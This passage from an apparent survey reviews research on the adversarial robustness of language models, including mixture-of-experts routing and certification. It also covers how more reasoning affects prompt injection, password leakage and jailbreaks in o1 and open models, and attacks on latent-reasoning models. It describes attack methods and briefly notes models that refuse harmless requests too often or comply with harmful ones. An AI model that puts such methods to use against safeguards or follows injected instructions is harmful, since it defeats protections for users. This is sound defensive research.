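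Attacks designed for diffusion models have done much better. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026) reports success rates of 82% to 92% at overcoming refusals, and adding gradient optimisation made its attack less effective. The attacker in that study had more control over the model than a prompt allows, and overcoming a refusal is different from causing a wrong answer to a trivia question. Even so, the result shows that a failed gradient search is weak evidence that a model resists other attacks. Few researchers have looked for attacks of this kind so far. A survey from June 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed's *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, lists only four papers that attack diffusion language models.

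## Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model runs only a small part of its parameters on each token, and the part it uses depends on the token, whereas a dense model runs all its parameters on every token. This lets developers build larger models without a matching rise in computation. Recent mixture-of-experts models include DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In these models, a typing error can also do harm in a second way, by changing which part of the network processes a word.

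### How the router chooses

In each layer of a Transformer, attention is followed by a feed-forward block, which processes every token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out the usual procedure for a token with vector x:

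1. The router gives every expert a score, s = W·x + b, where W and b are learned.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores. The others do not run.
3. It turns the k scores into weights that add up to 1, g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), and the layer returns the weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs 8 of them per token, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active at a time.

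Suppose a much smaller layer runs only the highest-scoring expert for each token. For one token, expert A scores 0.31, expert B scores 0.30 and the rest score less. A typing error elsewhere in the sentence shifts the token's vector slightly, so A's score falls to 0.304, B's rises to 0.306, and the layer runs B instead. If A's output is 5 and B's is 1, the layer's output drops from 5 to 1. If the layer had run both experts and added their outputs, each multiplied by its score, the result would have changed only from 1.85 to 1.83.

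Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, proved that an input drifting at random will almost surely reach a point where the model's output jumps because it switches experts, and that the first such point is a tie between just two experts. They then removed the jumps by letting experts just below the cutoff contribute a little. This lowered perplexity from 35.5 to 34.4 on clean Wikipedia text, and from 44.2 to 42.9 when an attack had swapped some of the words. But the attack raised perplexity by 24% with the jumps and by 25% without them. Since removing the jumps didn't make the model more robust, they were probably not the main source of damage.

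### Why the answer may not change

If expert B's output had been 4.9, the swap would hardly have mattered. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) derives this for a simplified layer that runs two experts with equal weight. In that layer, routing adds ‖¼ · (f_1 − f_2) · (s_1 − s_2)‖ to the layer's sensitivity, where f_1 and f_2 are the experts' outputs and s_1 and s_2 are the router's learned vectors for them. The term is zero when their outputs are equal. In a layer that runs eight experts, the one nearest the cutoff also has the smallest weight, at most an eighth of the total.

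Yoon and colleagues measured how much the choice of experts matters. They took correct solutions to hard maths problems, replaced the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B had chosen in its last layer with 32 alternative sets, and recorded the probability of the correct next token. For 78.7% of tokens, the alternatives gave that token an average probability above 90%, so the choice made little difference. For another 6.9%, the average was 50% or less. The choice mattered a lot for these tokens, whose probability was 40.2% under the router's own choice and 60.6% under the best alternative. GPT-OSS-20B and two other models showed the same pattern. However, the experiment changed only one layer at a time, and a typing error can change the choice in many layers at once.

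The router can choose different experts even for identical text. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran the same text and the same Qwen3-30B-A3B weights through two programs that differ only in how they round numbers. About 10% of the router's choices differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The average effect on the model's predictions was small, but probabilities differed by more than a factor of two about ten times as often as in a dense Qwen3 model. Forcing both programs to use the same experts removed most of this extra difference, so the routing had caused most of it.

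### Routing changes by layer

In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) perturbed SST-2 reviews and checked, layer by layer, whether each token still got the same set of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE. More than half of the tokens got a different set. A set counts as different even if only one expert changes, so small changes in routing can produce a high figure. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six experts per token, and if each had an independent 10% chance of being replaced, 47% of the sets would change.

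Studies disagree about which layers change most. *Variational Routing* (2026) reports that the first two layers are highly unstable when small random noise is added to a model's internal vectors. In *MoE-RBench*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) rewrote SST-2 reviews in other styles and found that routing in a small model called MoLM changed far more in the ninth layer (1,058 on their measure) than in the first (26) or last (18). They suggest that the middle layers adapt to unfamiliar wording by using different experts, but the wording could equally have disrupted the routing.

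### How random masking produces a guarantee

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate guarantees that no change to d or fewer tokens can alter the prediction. The number d is called the certified radius.

Wang and colleagues obtain certificates by randomized smoothing. Take a 20-word review, hide 18 of the words at random and have the model classify what is left. Repeat this many times and let the results vote. If an attacker changes one word, that word is visible in only 10% of the copies, so it can swing at most 10% of the votes. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same reasoning to programs that rank search results. In general, if the text has n words and each copy keeps s of them, the share of copies containing at least one of d changed words is

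Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The prediction is safe if the winner's lead is more than 2Δ. A vote of 90% to 10% gives a lead of 0.8, which is enough for four changed words (Δ = 0.37) but not for five (Δ = 0.45). The drawback is that the model has to classify reviews from two words.

The guarantee even covers replacing "good" with "terrible", after which the prediction ought to change.

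CertMoE adds a check on the router:

1. In each layer, it finds the experts that the masked copies use most often and puts them in a pool. For Qwen1.5-MoE on SST-2, the pool has 12 of the 60 experts.
2. It estimates how many words can change before one of the leading experts falls outside the pool.
3. It restricts the router to these pools and certifies the vote of the restricted model.
4. The final radius is the smallest found in any layer or in the vote. The stated confidence is 90%.

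There is a gap between the second and third steps because the pool covers the experts that a sentence uses most often, but a single token may use others. Restricting the router can therefore change the model, and the certificate then applies to the restricted version.

### CertMoE's results

Wang and colleagues report how many of 100 texts got a certificate for at least one changed word, and how many of those certificates TextFooler, TextBugger or DeepWordBug broke without exceeding the certified number of changes. They do not report the usual measures, average radii and certified accuracy, which they consider unsuitable when routing can change. RanMASK is an earlier smoothing method without the router check. All figures are percentages.

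| Model | Method | SST-2, certified | SST-2, broken | AG News, certified | AG News, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | RanMASK | 94 | 33.0 | 89 | 10.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | With CertMoE | 64 | 6.3 | 78 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | RanMASK | 89 | 39.3 | 72 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | With CertMoE | 44 | 9.1 | 31 | 6.5 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | RanMASK | 94 | 36.2 | 89 | 7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | With CertMoE | 38 | 0.0 | 27 | 0.0 |

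CertMoE works well as a filter here. For Qwen1.5-MoE on SST-2, the number of broken certificates fell from 31 to 4, while the number that survived fell only from 63 to 60. Some of the improvement may come from smaller radii, which allow the attacker fewer changes. However, the share of certificates that broke was also lower when Wang and colleagues compared attacks of equal strength on two of the models.

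Their explanation for the broken RanMASK certificates is less convincing. They argue that smoothing assumes a fixed network and that a router violates this assumption. But the voting argument only requires that identical masked copies get identical answers, which they do in a mixture-of-experts model, apart from rounding differences.

The amount of masking is a more likely cause. These tests hid only 20% of the words, so in a 20-word review a changed word is visible in 80% of the copies and could swing 80% of the votes, enough to overturn any lead. The method could produce certificates only because it multiplies Δ by another factor, which reflects how the copies containing a changed word tend to vote. Wang and colleagues estimate this factor from samples and do not prove a limit on it.

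Results with larger pools give further reason to doubt the certificates. With pools of 24 to 48 experts instead of 12, attacks broke 41% to 48% of the certificates, more than without CertMoE. A valid guarantee at 90% confidence should hold for any pool size. The paper does not include the same test on a dense model, which would show whether routing has anything to do with the failures. Its attacks were also not adaptive, since none were designed to push experts out of the pool.

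### Sparse and dense language models

Chen and colleagues compared three mixture-of-experts (or "sparse") models with dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. The models date from 2020 to 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with each sparse model listed after its dense counterpart. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI questions whose answers superficial cues don't give away, and the last column averages ten rewritten versions of SST-2.

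| Model | Type | SNLI | SNLI-hard | ANLI | SST-2 | SST-2, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Dense | 91.0 | 80.2 | 48.3 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Switch-base | Sparse | 92.0 | 82.4 | 50.4 | 94.5 | 90.2 |
| Pythia-410M | Dense | 89.2 | 77.4 | 45.5 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| MoLM-350M | Sparse | 90.4 | 81.2 | 48.1 | 94.4 | 89.4 |
| OpenLlama-3B | Dense | 93.1 | 83.3 | 55.3 | 96.8 | 90.8 |
| LlamaMoE-3B | Sparse | 92.4 | 83.7 | 57.2 | 96.6 | 91.1 |

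In every pair, the sparse model did better on all three harder tests. On the rewritten reviews, its performance also fell slightly less in relative terms, for example by 4.5% for Switch-base compared with 5.4% for T5-base.

The sparse models have far more parameters in total, which could explain their higher scores without any benefit from routing. Chen and colleagues reply that the sparse models gained more on the adversarial questions than on the standard ones. This is true in percentage points, but the standard scores had less room to rise. For two of the three model pairs, the percentage reduction in errors was larger on the standard questions. For example, when trained on both SNLI and ANLI, Switch-base made 10% fewer errors than T5-base on SNLI and 4% fewer on ANLI, the adversarial set.

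In *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) controlled for model size by splitting a trained T5-base into 96 experts. With 40 experts active, the split model lost less accuracy than the dense original when SST-2 text contained swapped words or keyboard errors, and it was also more accurate on the noisy text.

Their theory suggests this is because a dense model picks up noise from all its features, while an expert receives only the features relevant to its own inputs. In a simple linear case with one feature per expert, the errors are proportional to v / (v + σ²) for the sparse model and v / (p·v + σ²) for the dense one, where v is the feature's variance, σ² is the noise variance and p is the share of inputs belonging to each expert. With four equally used experts, v = 8 and σ² = 1, the dense model's error is three times as large. This assumes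 that the router always chooses correctly, and Sun and colleagues show that a wrong choice can make the sparse model worse.

They also trained small sparse and dense classifiers on T5-small's internal vectors. The sparse classifiers had their largest advantage under word swaps on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. But swapping two words often makes a sentence ungrammatical, so a classifier that keeps its answer may have missed the change.

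There is little other evidence on text. *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025) reports that a different router improved predictions on text with randomly replaced words, but it compares only sparse models. The sparse GPT-OSS-120b and the dense Llama-3.3-70B lost about the same share of their above-chance accuracy on reworded MMLU questions, but they differ in much more than routing. No published study seems to have run fresh attacks on a matched pair of sparse and dense language models.

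### Attacks on sparse image classifiers

More research covers images than text, and its results may not carry over to text. Puigcerver and colleagues found that attacks often changed which experts processed an input, yet sparse models were more robust than dense ones that used the same amount of computation. In *Robust Experts* (2025), Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues found that expert layers helped mainly when combined with adversarial training.

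Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, concluded that experts are more vulnerable to attack than routers. Their model's accuracy on small photographs was 92.1% without an attack, 54.7% when the attack targeted the router, and 3.1% when it targeted the experts.

The same attack aimed at the whole model left it with 52.5% accuracy. This overstates the model's robustness, because images made by targeting the experts were within the same limits and fooled the complete model far more often. The attack on the whole model failed to find these images, perhaps because the router caused gradient masking. Routers in language models might also cause it.

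## Models trained to reason before answering

OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek R1 and many later models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this largely by rewarding reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Longer reasoning takes more computation because the model runs once for every token it writes. Researchers call this computation inference-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

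Reasoning gives a model a chance to recover from a perturbed question. The model can restate the facts, work out what a misspelt word must be, or redo a calculation that looks wrong. But the answer then also depends on the reasoning, which can contain its own mistakes.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted mistakes in partly worked solutions to GSM8K maths problems and had 13 models complete the solutions. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons and gets 42 more, and the planted line gave the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the planted line said that 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the error, recalculated and got the right answer, though this mistake is much easier to spot.

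A planted arithmetic error lowered accuracy from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B, from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini and from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no worse with the error than with a correct partial solution. Irrelevant remarks between correct steps hardly affected any model except the smallest. The experiment shows what happens after a mistake but does not measure how often a perturbed question causes one. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues graded the models' reasoning from 0 to 100 and found that perturbations lowered the grade by about 2.6 points. They conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the perturbation has not damaged the reasoning.

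### More reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini

The best-known evidence that reasoning protects a model comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training either model against the attacks. Most of the tasks with checkable answers were maths: addition, multiplication and problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K.

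Each prompt contained a marked passage, an instruction to ignore everything in it, and then the problem. The attacker controlled only the passage and aimed for one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. The problem stayed intact, so the test is closer to Jia and Liang's added sentences than to typing errors. It is easier for the model in one respect, because the prompt identifies the text to ignore.

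The attack success rate here is the share of all sampled answers that match the attacker's target. Any other wrong answer counts as a failed attack, so a model with a rate of zero may still have answered some problems wrong.

One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Although longer passages worked better, the success rate at any given length fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. But when the target was seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest amounts of reasoning, worked better with a little more, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first did too little computation to carry out the attacker's extra step.

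In the second attack, which was new, another language model wrote up to 25 passages and learned from its failures. More reasoning also made this attack less successful. In a third test, the models answered factual questions using a web page that contained the answer and planted instructions to output a particular word instead. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

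The success rate did not always reach zero. One white-box attack replaced the words in the passage with vectors optimised by gradient descent. An ordinary user could not enter these vectors. With enough unrestricted vectors, the attack succeeded nearly every time. When the researchers limited the vectors to the length of those for ordinary tokens, more reasoning helped the models resist the attack, but it still worked well with enough vectors. Zaremba and colleagues warn that this limit also made the search harder, so the result may overstate the models' robustness, as with the gradient search on diffusion models.

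An attacker can also interfere with the reasoning itself. One kind of added text made o1-mini reason less and give the attacker's answer more often, but it had much less effect on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on cases with reasoning of median length, except at the lowest requested level of reasoning. The researchers suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops. The hardest cases may also have led to both long reasoning and errors.

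The results for refusals of harmful requests were mixed, partly because people often disagreed about which answers broke the rules. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a prohibited answer from o1-preview at the lowest level of reasoning, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers replayed successful attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

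### Open models and visible reasoning

OpenAI gave few details of how it controlled the amount of reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on twelve open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using a simple method called budget forcing. If the reasoning reaches a set number of tokens, the program ends it and prompts the model for a final answer. If the model stops early, the program adds "Wait," to make the model continue. The budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

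The main test measured robustness as the share of unrelated requests that a model ignored when they were hidden in a text it had to work on. In one example, the model had to explain a law on company accounts, and the text about the law ended with a request to say what books are mostly made of. QwQ-32B's robustness rose from about 35% with 100 reasoning tokens to about 75% with 16,000. On a test of keeping a password secret, the same model improved from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, with Qwen3-8B staying at around 70%.

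Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the prompt, which explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the text. More tokens gave the models more room to recall and apply this rule. But the low end of the token range may exaggerate the benefit. These models normally write long chains of reasoning, and cutting a chain off after 100 tokens may leave the model in a worse state than one that never reasons.

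The trend reversed when the researchers judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. A model failed if its reasoning contained an answer to the hidden request, even if its final answer ignored the request. For R1-Qwen-14B, robustness fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% with 16,000.

Some decline was inevitable. If every token has at least a probability p of containing something forbidden, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

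1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, the chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Adding tokens can never lower it, so only the size of the decline is informative.

How much this decline matters depends on what the attacker wants. A model that writes "paper" while working out that it should ignore the question about books has made no mistake, and Wu and colleagues agree that the decline is less worrying in this case. But a password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, and on the password test R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell by roughly 60% as the budget grew.

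Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem. Some models can call other software while they reason, and an unsafe call has consequences even if nobody reads the reasoning. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 87% of the time with 8,000. This is the only one of Wu and colleagues' tests in which longer reasoning led to more harmful actions, not just more forbidden text.

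### Whether the input must look familiar

Extra reasoning helped much less with adversarial images. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs altered to fool image models, attacks still succeeded 39% of the time against a version of o1 that accepts images, even at the highest amount of reasoning. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Reasoning longer would therefore do little for a model that can no longer make out the image.

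One of their examples is an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-v1.5, an ordinary image-and-text model, described it as a person swimming. Given only that description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the label "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. Delta2-LLaVA, which had extensive adversarial training on altered images, described a black bird, possibly a duck. Given that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more.

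They then had five models label the photographs directly, with and without step-by-step reasoning. FARE-LLaVA had lighter adversarial training than Delta2-LLaVA, and the other three had none. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original, direct | Original, reasoning | Altered, direct | Altered, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
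| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

(The two large models chose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30.)

On altered images, only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly by the researchers' strict standard, but FARE-LLaVA's gain was only three points, or six photographs, larger than LLaVA-v1.5's. Whether this test supports the hypothesis depends on how the gains are measured. Relative to their starting scores, all three LLaVA models gained 17% to 18%. The share of errors removed does follow the hypothesis, at 10% for LLaVA-v1.5, 22% for FARE-LLaVA and 29% for Delta2-LLaVA.

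Another experiment counted the search steps a white-box attack needed to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. The extra compute came from adding an instruction to trust a written description over the image, and then repeating that instruction. When the attack could make large changes to the image, it needed 25.4 steps against Delta2-LLaVA without the instruction, 50.8 with it and 63.2 with five copies. Against LLaVA-v1.5, it needed 6.2, 7.2 and 7.4 steps. FARE-LLaVA benefited more when the attack was limited to smaller changes, which keep the image closer to the training data. The attack went from 18.8 steps to 27.2 with smaller changes, compared with 6.7 to 9.2 with large ones.

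These results fit the hypothesis, but about two thirds of the gain for the more robust models came from including the instruction once. Repeating a sentence in the prompt is also a poor substitute for reasoning. A test on a real reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, is more relevant. The model gained little from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues gave its image-processing component some adversarial training.

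A more robust model does not always benefit more from longer reasoning. Among further versions of InternVL, those trained on the smallest alterations were the most accurate on altered images to begin with, but they gained less from it. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that training had already achieved most of the possible gain.

They did not test the hypothesis on text attacks, but it fits the o1 results reasonably well, since reasoning stopped attacks written in ordinary words more easily than attacks using optimised vectors that resemble no word in the training data.

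### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Writing out thousands of tokens is slow, so some researchers train models to reason without words. After reading a question x, such a model computes a vector h_1 and feeds it back into itself to get the next one:

h_i = f(x, h_1, …, h_(i−1))

A latent reasoning model writes its answer after around ten vectors. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues tested five of these models on 300 arithmetic questions from GSM8K and 100 each from SVAMP and MultiArith. They compared them with two models that write out their reasoning, Llama-3.2-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

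Their white-box attack put three or five tokens in front of each question. They used a gradient-guided search to find tokens that would make a particular wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the five-token attack.

| Model | Reasoning | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, attacked | SVAMP, clean | SVAMP, attacked | MultiArith, clean | MultiArith, attacked |
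|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written | 40.7 | 25.3 | 58.0 | 37.0 | 61.0 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeek distilled | Written | 77.3 | 61.4 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| CODI | Hidden | 56.0 | 3.9 | 61.0 | 2.0 | 98.0 | 7.0 |
| SIM-CoT | Hidden | 42.7 | 0.9 | 36.0 | 1.7 | 93.0 | 1.3 |
| PCCoT | Hidden | 48.3 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 0.7 | 95.0 | 3.7 |
| CoLaR | Hidden | 27.3 | 0.2 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 1.0 |
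| RoT | Hidden | 24.3 | 4.2 | 49.0 | 11.3 | 58.0 | 3.7 |

Three-token prefixes did almost as much damage, leaving none of the hidden-vector models above 8% on GSM8K. Another language model judged that very few of the three-token prefixes, and none of the five-token ones, could change a problem's correct answer, so such changes don't explain these losses.

Only CODI and CoLaR can be compared closely with a baseline, because each started from a model that was also tested as one. CODI started from Llama-3.2-1B and CoLaR from a distilled DeepSeek model. On GSM8K, CODI lost 93% of its accuracy and Llama lost 38%, while CoLaR lost 99% and DeepSeek lost 21%. SIM-CoT and PCCoT are built on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so comparing them with the larger baselines provides little evidence about the effect of hidden reasoning.

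The attack may also suit hidden-vector models better. Their reasoning is a short chain of continuous calculations, so the gradient can pass from the answer back to the prefix. Written reasoning interrupts this path whenever the model picks a token, which may have caused gradient masking in the two baselines.

Chen and colleagues also ran tests that needed no gradients. One put irrelevant numerical facts, such as "There are 24 hours in a day", before the questions. Averaged over 30 such facts, CODI lost 36% of its previously correct GSM8K answers and Llama 27%, while CoLaR lost 68% and DeepSeek 14%. The models with written reasoning still did better, but the gap between CODI and Llama was much smaller than under the optimised attack. Prefixes of five random tokens also lowered accuracy, but they harmed the hidden-vector models less than the numerical facts did.

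The hidden-vector models seem particularly vulnerable to numbers. About 70% of the five-token prefixes that the search found against CODI contained a number, compared with 1% of those against Llama. When the search could not use numbers, CODI's accuracy fell to 26% instead of 8%.

To see whether the damage passed through the reasoning, they swapped the reasoning between clean and attacked versions of each question. When CoLaR was given a clean question with reasoning from the attacked version, its accuracy fell from 27.3% to 1.0%. RoT's barely changed, from 24.3% to 23.7%, so its hidden vectors had little influence on its answers. In the same test, Qwen3-0.6B, which writes out its reasoning, fell from 70.7% to 35.3% on clean questions. Clean reasoning raised its accuracy on attacked questions from 32.3% to 70.3%. Qwen3-0.6B's answer apparently follows its written reasoning almost regardless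 of the question, so the reasoning protects the model only if the reasoning stays correct.

### More compute and different training

Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning without changing the models' weights, as did Wu and colleagues. Their gains therefore come from compute, at least in models already trained to reason. Neither experiment shows that a reasoning model is more robust than an ordinary one. Showing that would require training two models from the same starting point, only one of them to reason. McDonald and colleagues varied both compute and training, and found that the benefit of compute depended on earlier training. CODI and CoLaR differ from their baselines in both training and the form of their reasoning, so reasoning in hidden vectors may not be the only cause of their weakness.

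In both the o1 tests and Wu and colleagues' main test, where the models were protected, the original question was intact somewhere in the prompt and the model had instructions about which text to disregard. Neither condition holds for a question full of typing errors.

Zhu and colleagues also ran their typing-error tests on GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on. Accuracy on clean text was almost the same as with reasoning off, but the accuracy loss grew from 9.3 to 14.7 points with wrong-key errors and from 5.0 to 8.7 points with swapped letters. The extra compute used for reasoning seems to have made the model less robust.

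The evidence is thin, however. With wrong-key errors, the reasoning mode got 23 fewer of the 400 questions right, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. Fourteen of the 23 came from HellaSwag, and reasoning helped on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Zhu and colleagues think early misreadings spread through the longer reasoning, but they saw only the final answers. Some of the errors also changed numbers, and reasoning cannot recover the original ones.

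Rewriting the question first can reduce accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B correct noisy questions before answering, the model recovered half of the accuracy it had lost to wrong-key typos on GSM8K. On BoolQ, however, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model changed details in the passage that were needed for the answer.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also compares refusals by four models, each with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, none consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three tended to comply too often, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse too often.

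Reasoning can be the better choice even when it increases the loss under noise. GPT-4o scored 42% on clean GSM8K questions when it answered directly and 90% when it reasoned step by step. With swapped letters, those scores fell to 40% and 70%. Reasoning increased the loss from 2 points to 20, but the model still answered far more of the noisy questions correctly with it.

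## Larger models, adversarial training, fine-tuning and compression

Developers often keep a model's architecture but make it larger, train it further or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware. A company may test one version and release another, so it matters whether a robustness result still holds after such changes.

### Larger models without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Pythia helps isolate the effect of size because all ten models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

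The researchers fine-tuned each Pythia model on six binary classification tasks: spotting spam, judging IMDB movie reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and picking the longer of two words. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on only the first four. The attacks added 10 or 25 mostly meaningless tokens to the text. One attack used random tokens, another used gradients to choose them, and a third built up the string without gradients. The researchers generated every attack anew and checked a sample by hand to make sure the correct answers had not changed.

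Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On movie reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word lengths, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on movie reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

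The success rates cannot be compared between tasks because the gradient search ran for ten steps on some and two on others. The helpfulness results are also hard to interpret, since even the largest Pythia model got only about 61% of the clean examples right.

The pattern was clearer among the Qwen2.5 models that had been through safety training, where larger models kept refusing harmful requests under attack more reliably. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, which they think larger models learn from more efficiently. Size also seems to help with altered maths problems. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B lost 11.5 points on them and Llama-3.1-8B lost 16.4. But the spam result shows that a developer can't test a small, cheap model and assume that a larger one in the same family is at least as robust.

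### What more compute does for an attacker

The attack success rate rose smoothly as the attacker spent more compute. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute, Howe and colleagues fitted the relationship

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a

where a and b are constants for a given model, task and attack. The left side is the odds of success. If a were 0.5, for example, four times the compute would double the odds, raising a success rate of 10% to about 18%. A robustness score therefore depends on the attacker's budget, and a low success rate after ten steps may be much higher after a hundred.

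Attacking a larger model takes more compute because the attacker has to run the model at every step. This can make larger models look more robust than they are. In *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on refusals, a gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion one. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the difference is the extra compute needed to run it. For an attack that uses less compute, the compute needed rose by a factor of only 2.8, and the success rate within ten queries fell only slightly, from 99% against the smaller model to 94% against the larger.

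### Adversarial training

For adversarial training, Howe and colleagues started from the fine-tuned classifiers and repeated this loop:

1. Attack 200 training examples, searching for the additions that work best against the current model.
2. Add the altered examples, with their correct labels, to a pool.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean training data. The first round uses 200 altered examples and 800 clean ones. From the fourth round on, the proportions are reversed.
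4. Train the model on these 1,000 examples and return to step 1.

After the fourth round, the program favours recent examples and those on which the model does worst. It also lengthens the gradient search from 8 steps to 64 as training goes on, because the early attacks soon stop working.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas in the image experiments on Mamba, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 14 points.

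Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. This seems to be mostly because they started out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved at similar rates, and that larger models kept any initial advantage but did not extend it.

Larger models were also less compute-efficient. The largest Pythia has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each training round takes roughly 1,500 times as much compute. To match the smallest model's compute use, it would have to train for 1/1,500 as many rounds, but the smallest models trained for only 60 rounds and the largest for 5.

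Training on the right examples can matter more than model size. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tests whether models detect when a changed number makes a true claim false. A 0.6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such changes, specifically for this task, beat GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an untuned 32-billion-parameter model by at least 14 points. The test measures overstability, because the edits change the correct answer.

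### Attacks not used in training

A model that resists the attack used in its training may still fail against others. The table summarises what happened when Howe and colleagues changed the attack after training.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, up to 64 steps | The same search, 128 steps | Models of every size became more robust |
| Gradient search | Weaker search without gradients | Models of every size became more robust |
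| Random tokens | Gradient search | Small models improved from above 95% attack success to below 75%, and large ones improved less |
| Gradient search, tokens at the end | Tokens inserted 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness, and some small ones gained little |
| Gradient search, tokens at the end | Tokens at the start | No model was reliably robust |

The last result suggests that the models had partly learned to give less weight to the end of the text, which would not help against an attack at the beginning. This result comes from a single run because the test was expensive. The benefit of size also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, withstood tokens inserted near the end on the spam task but not on the harder harmlessness task.

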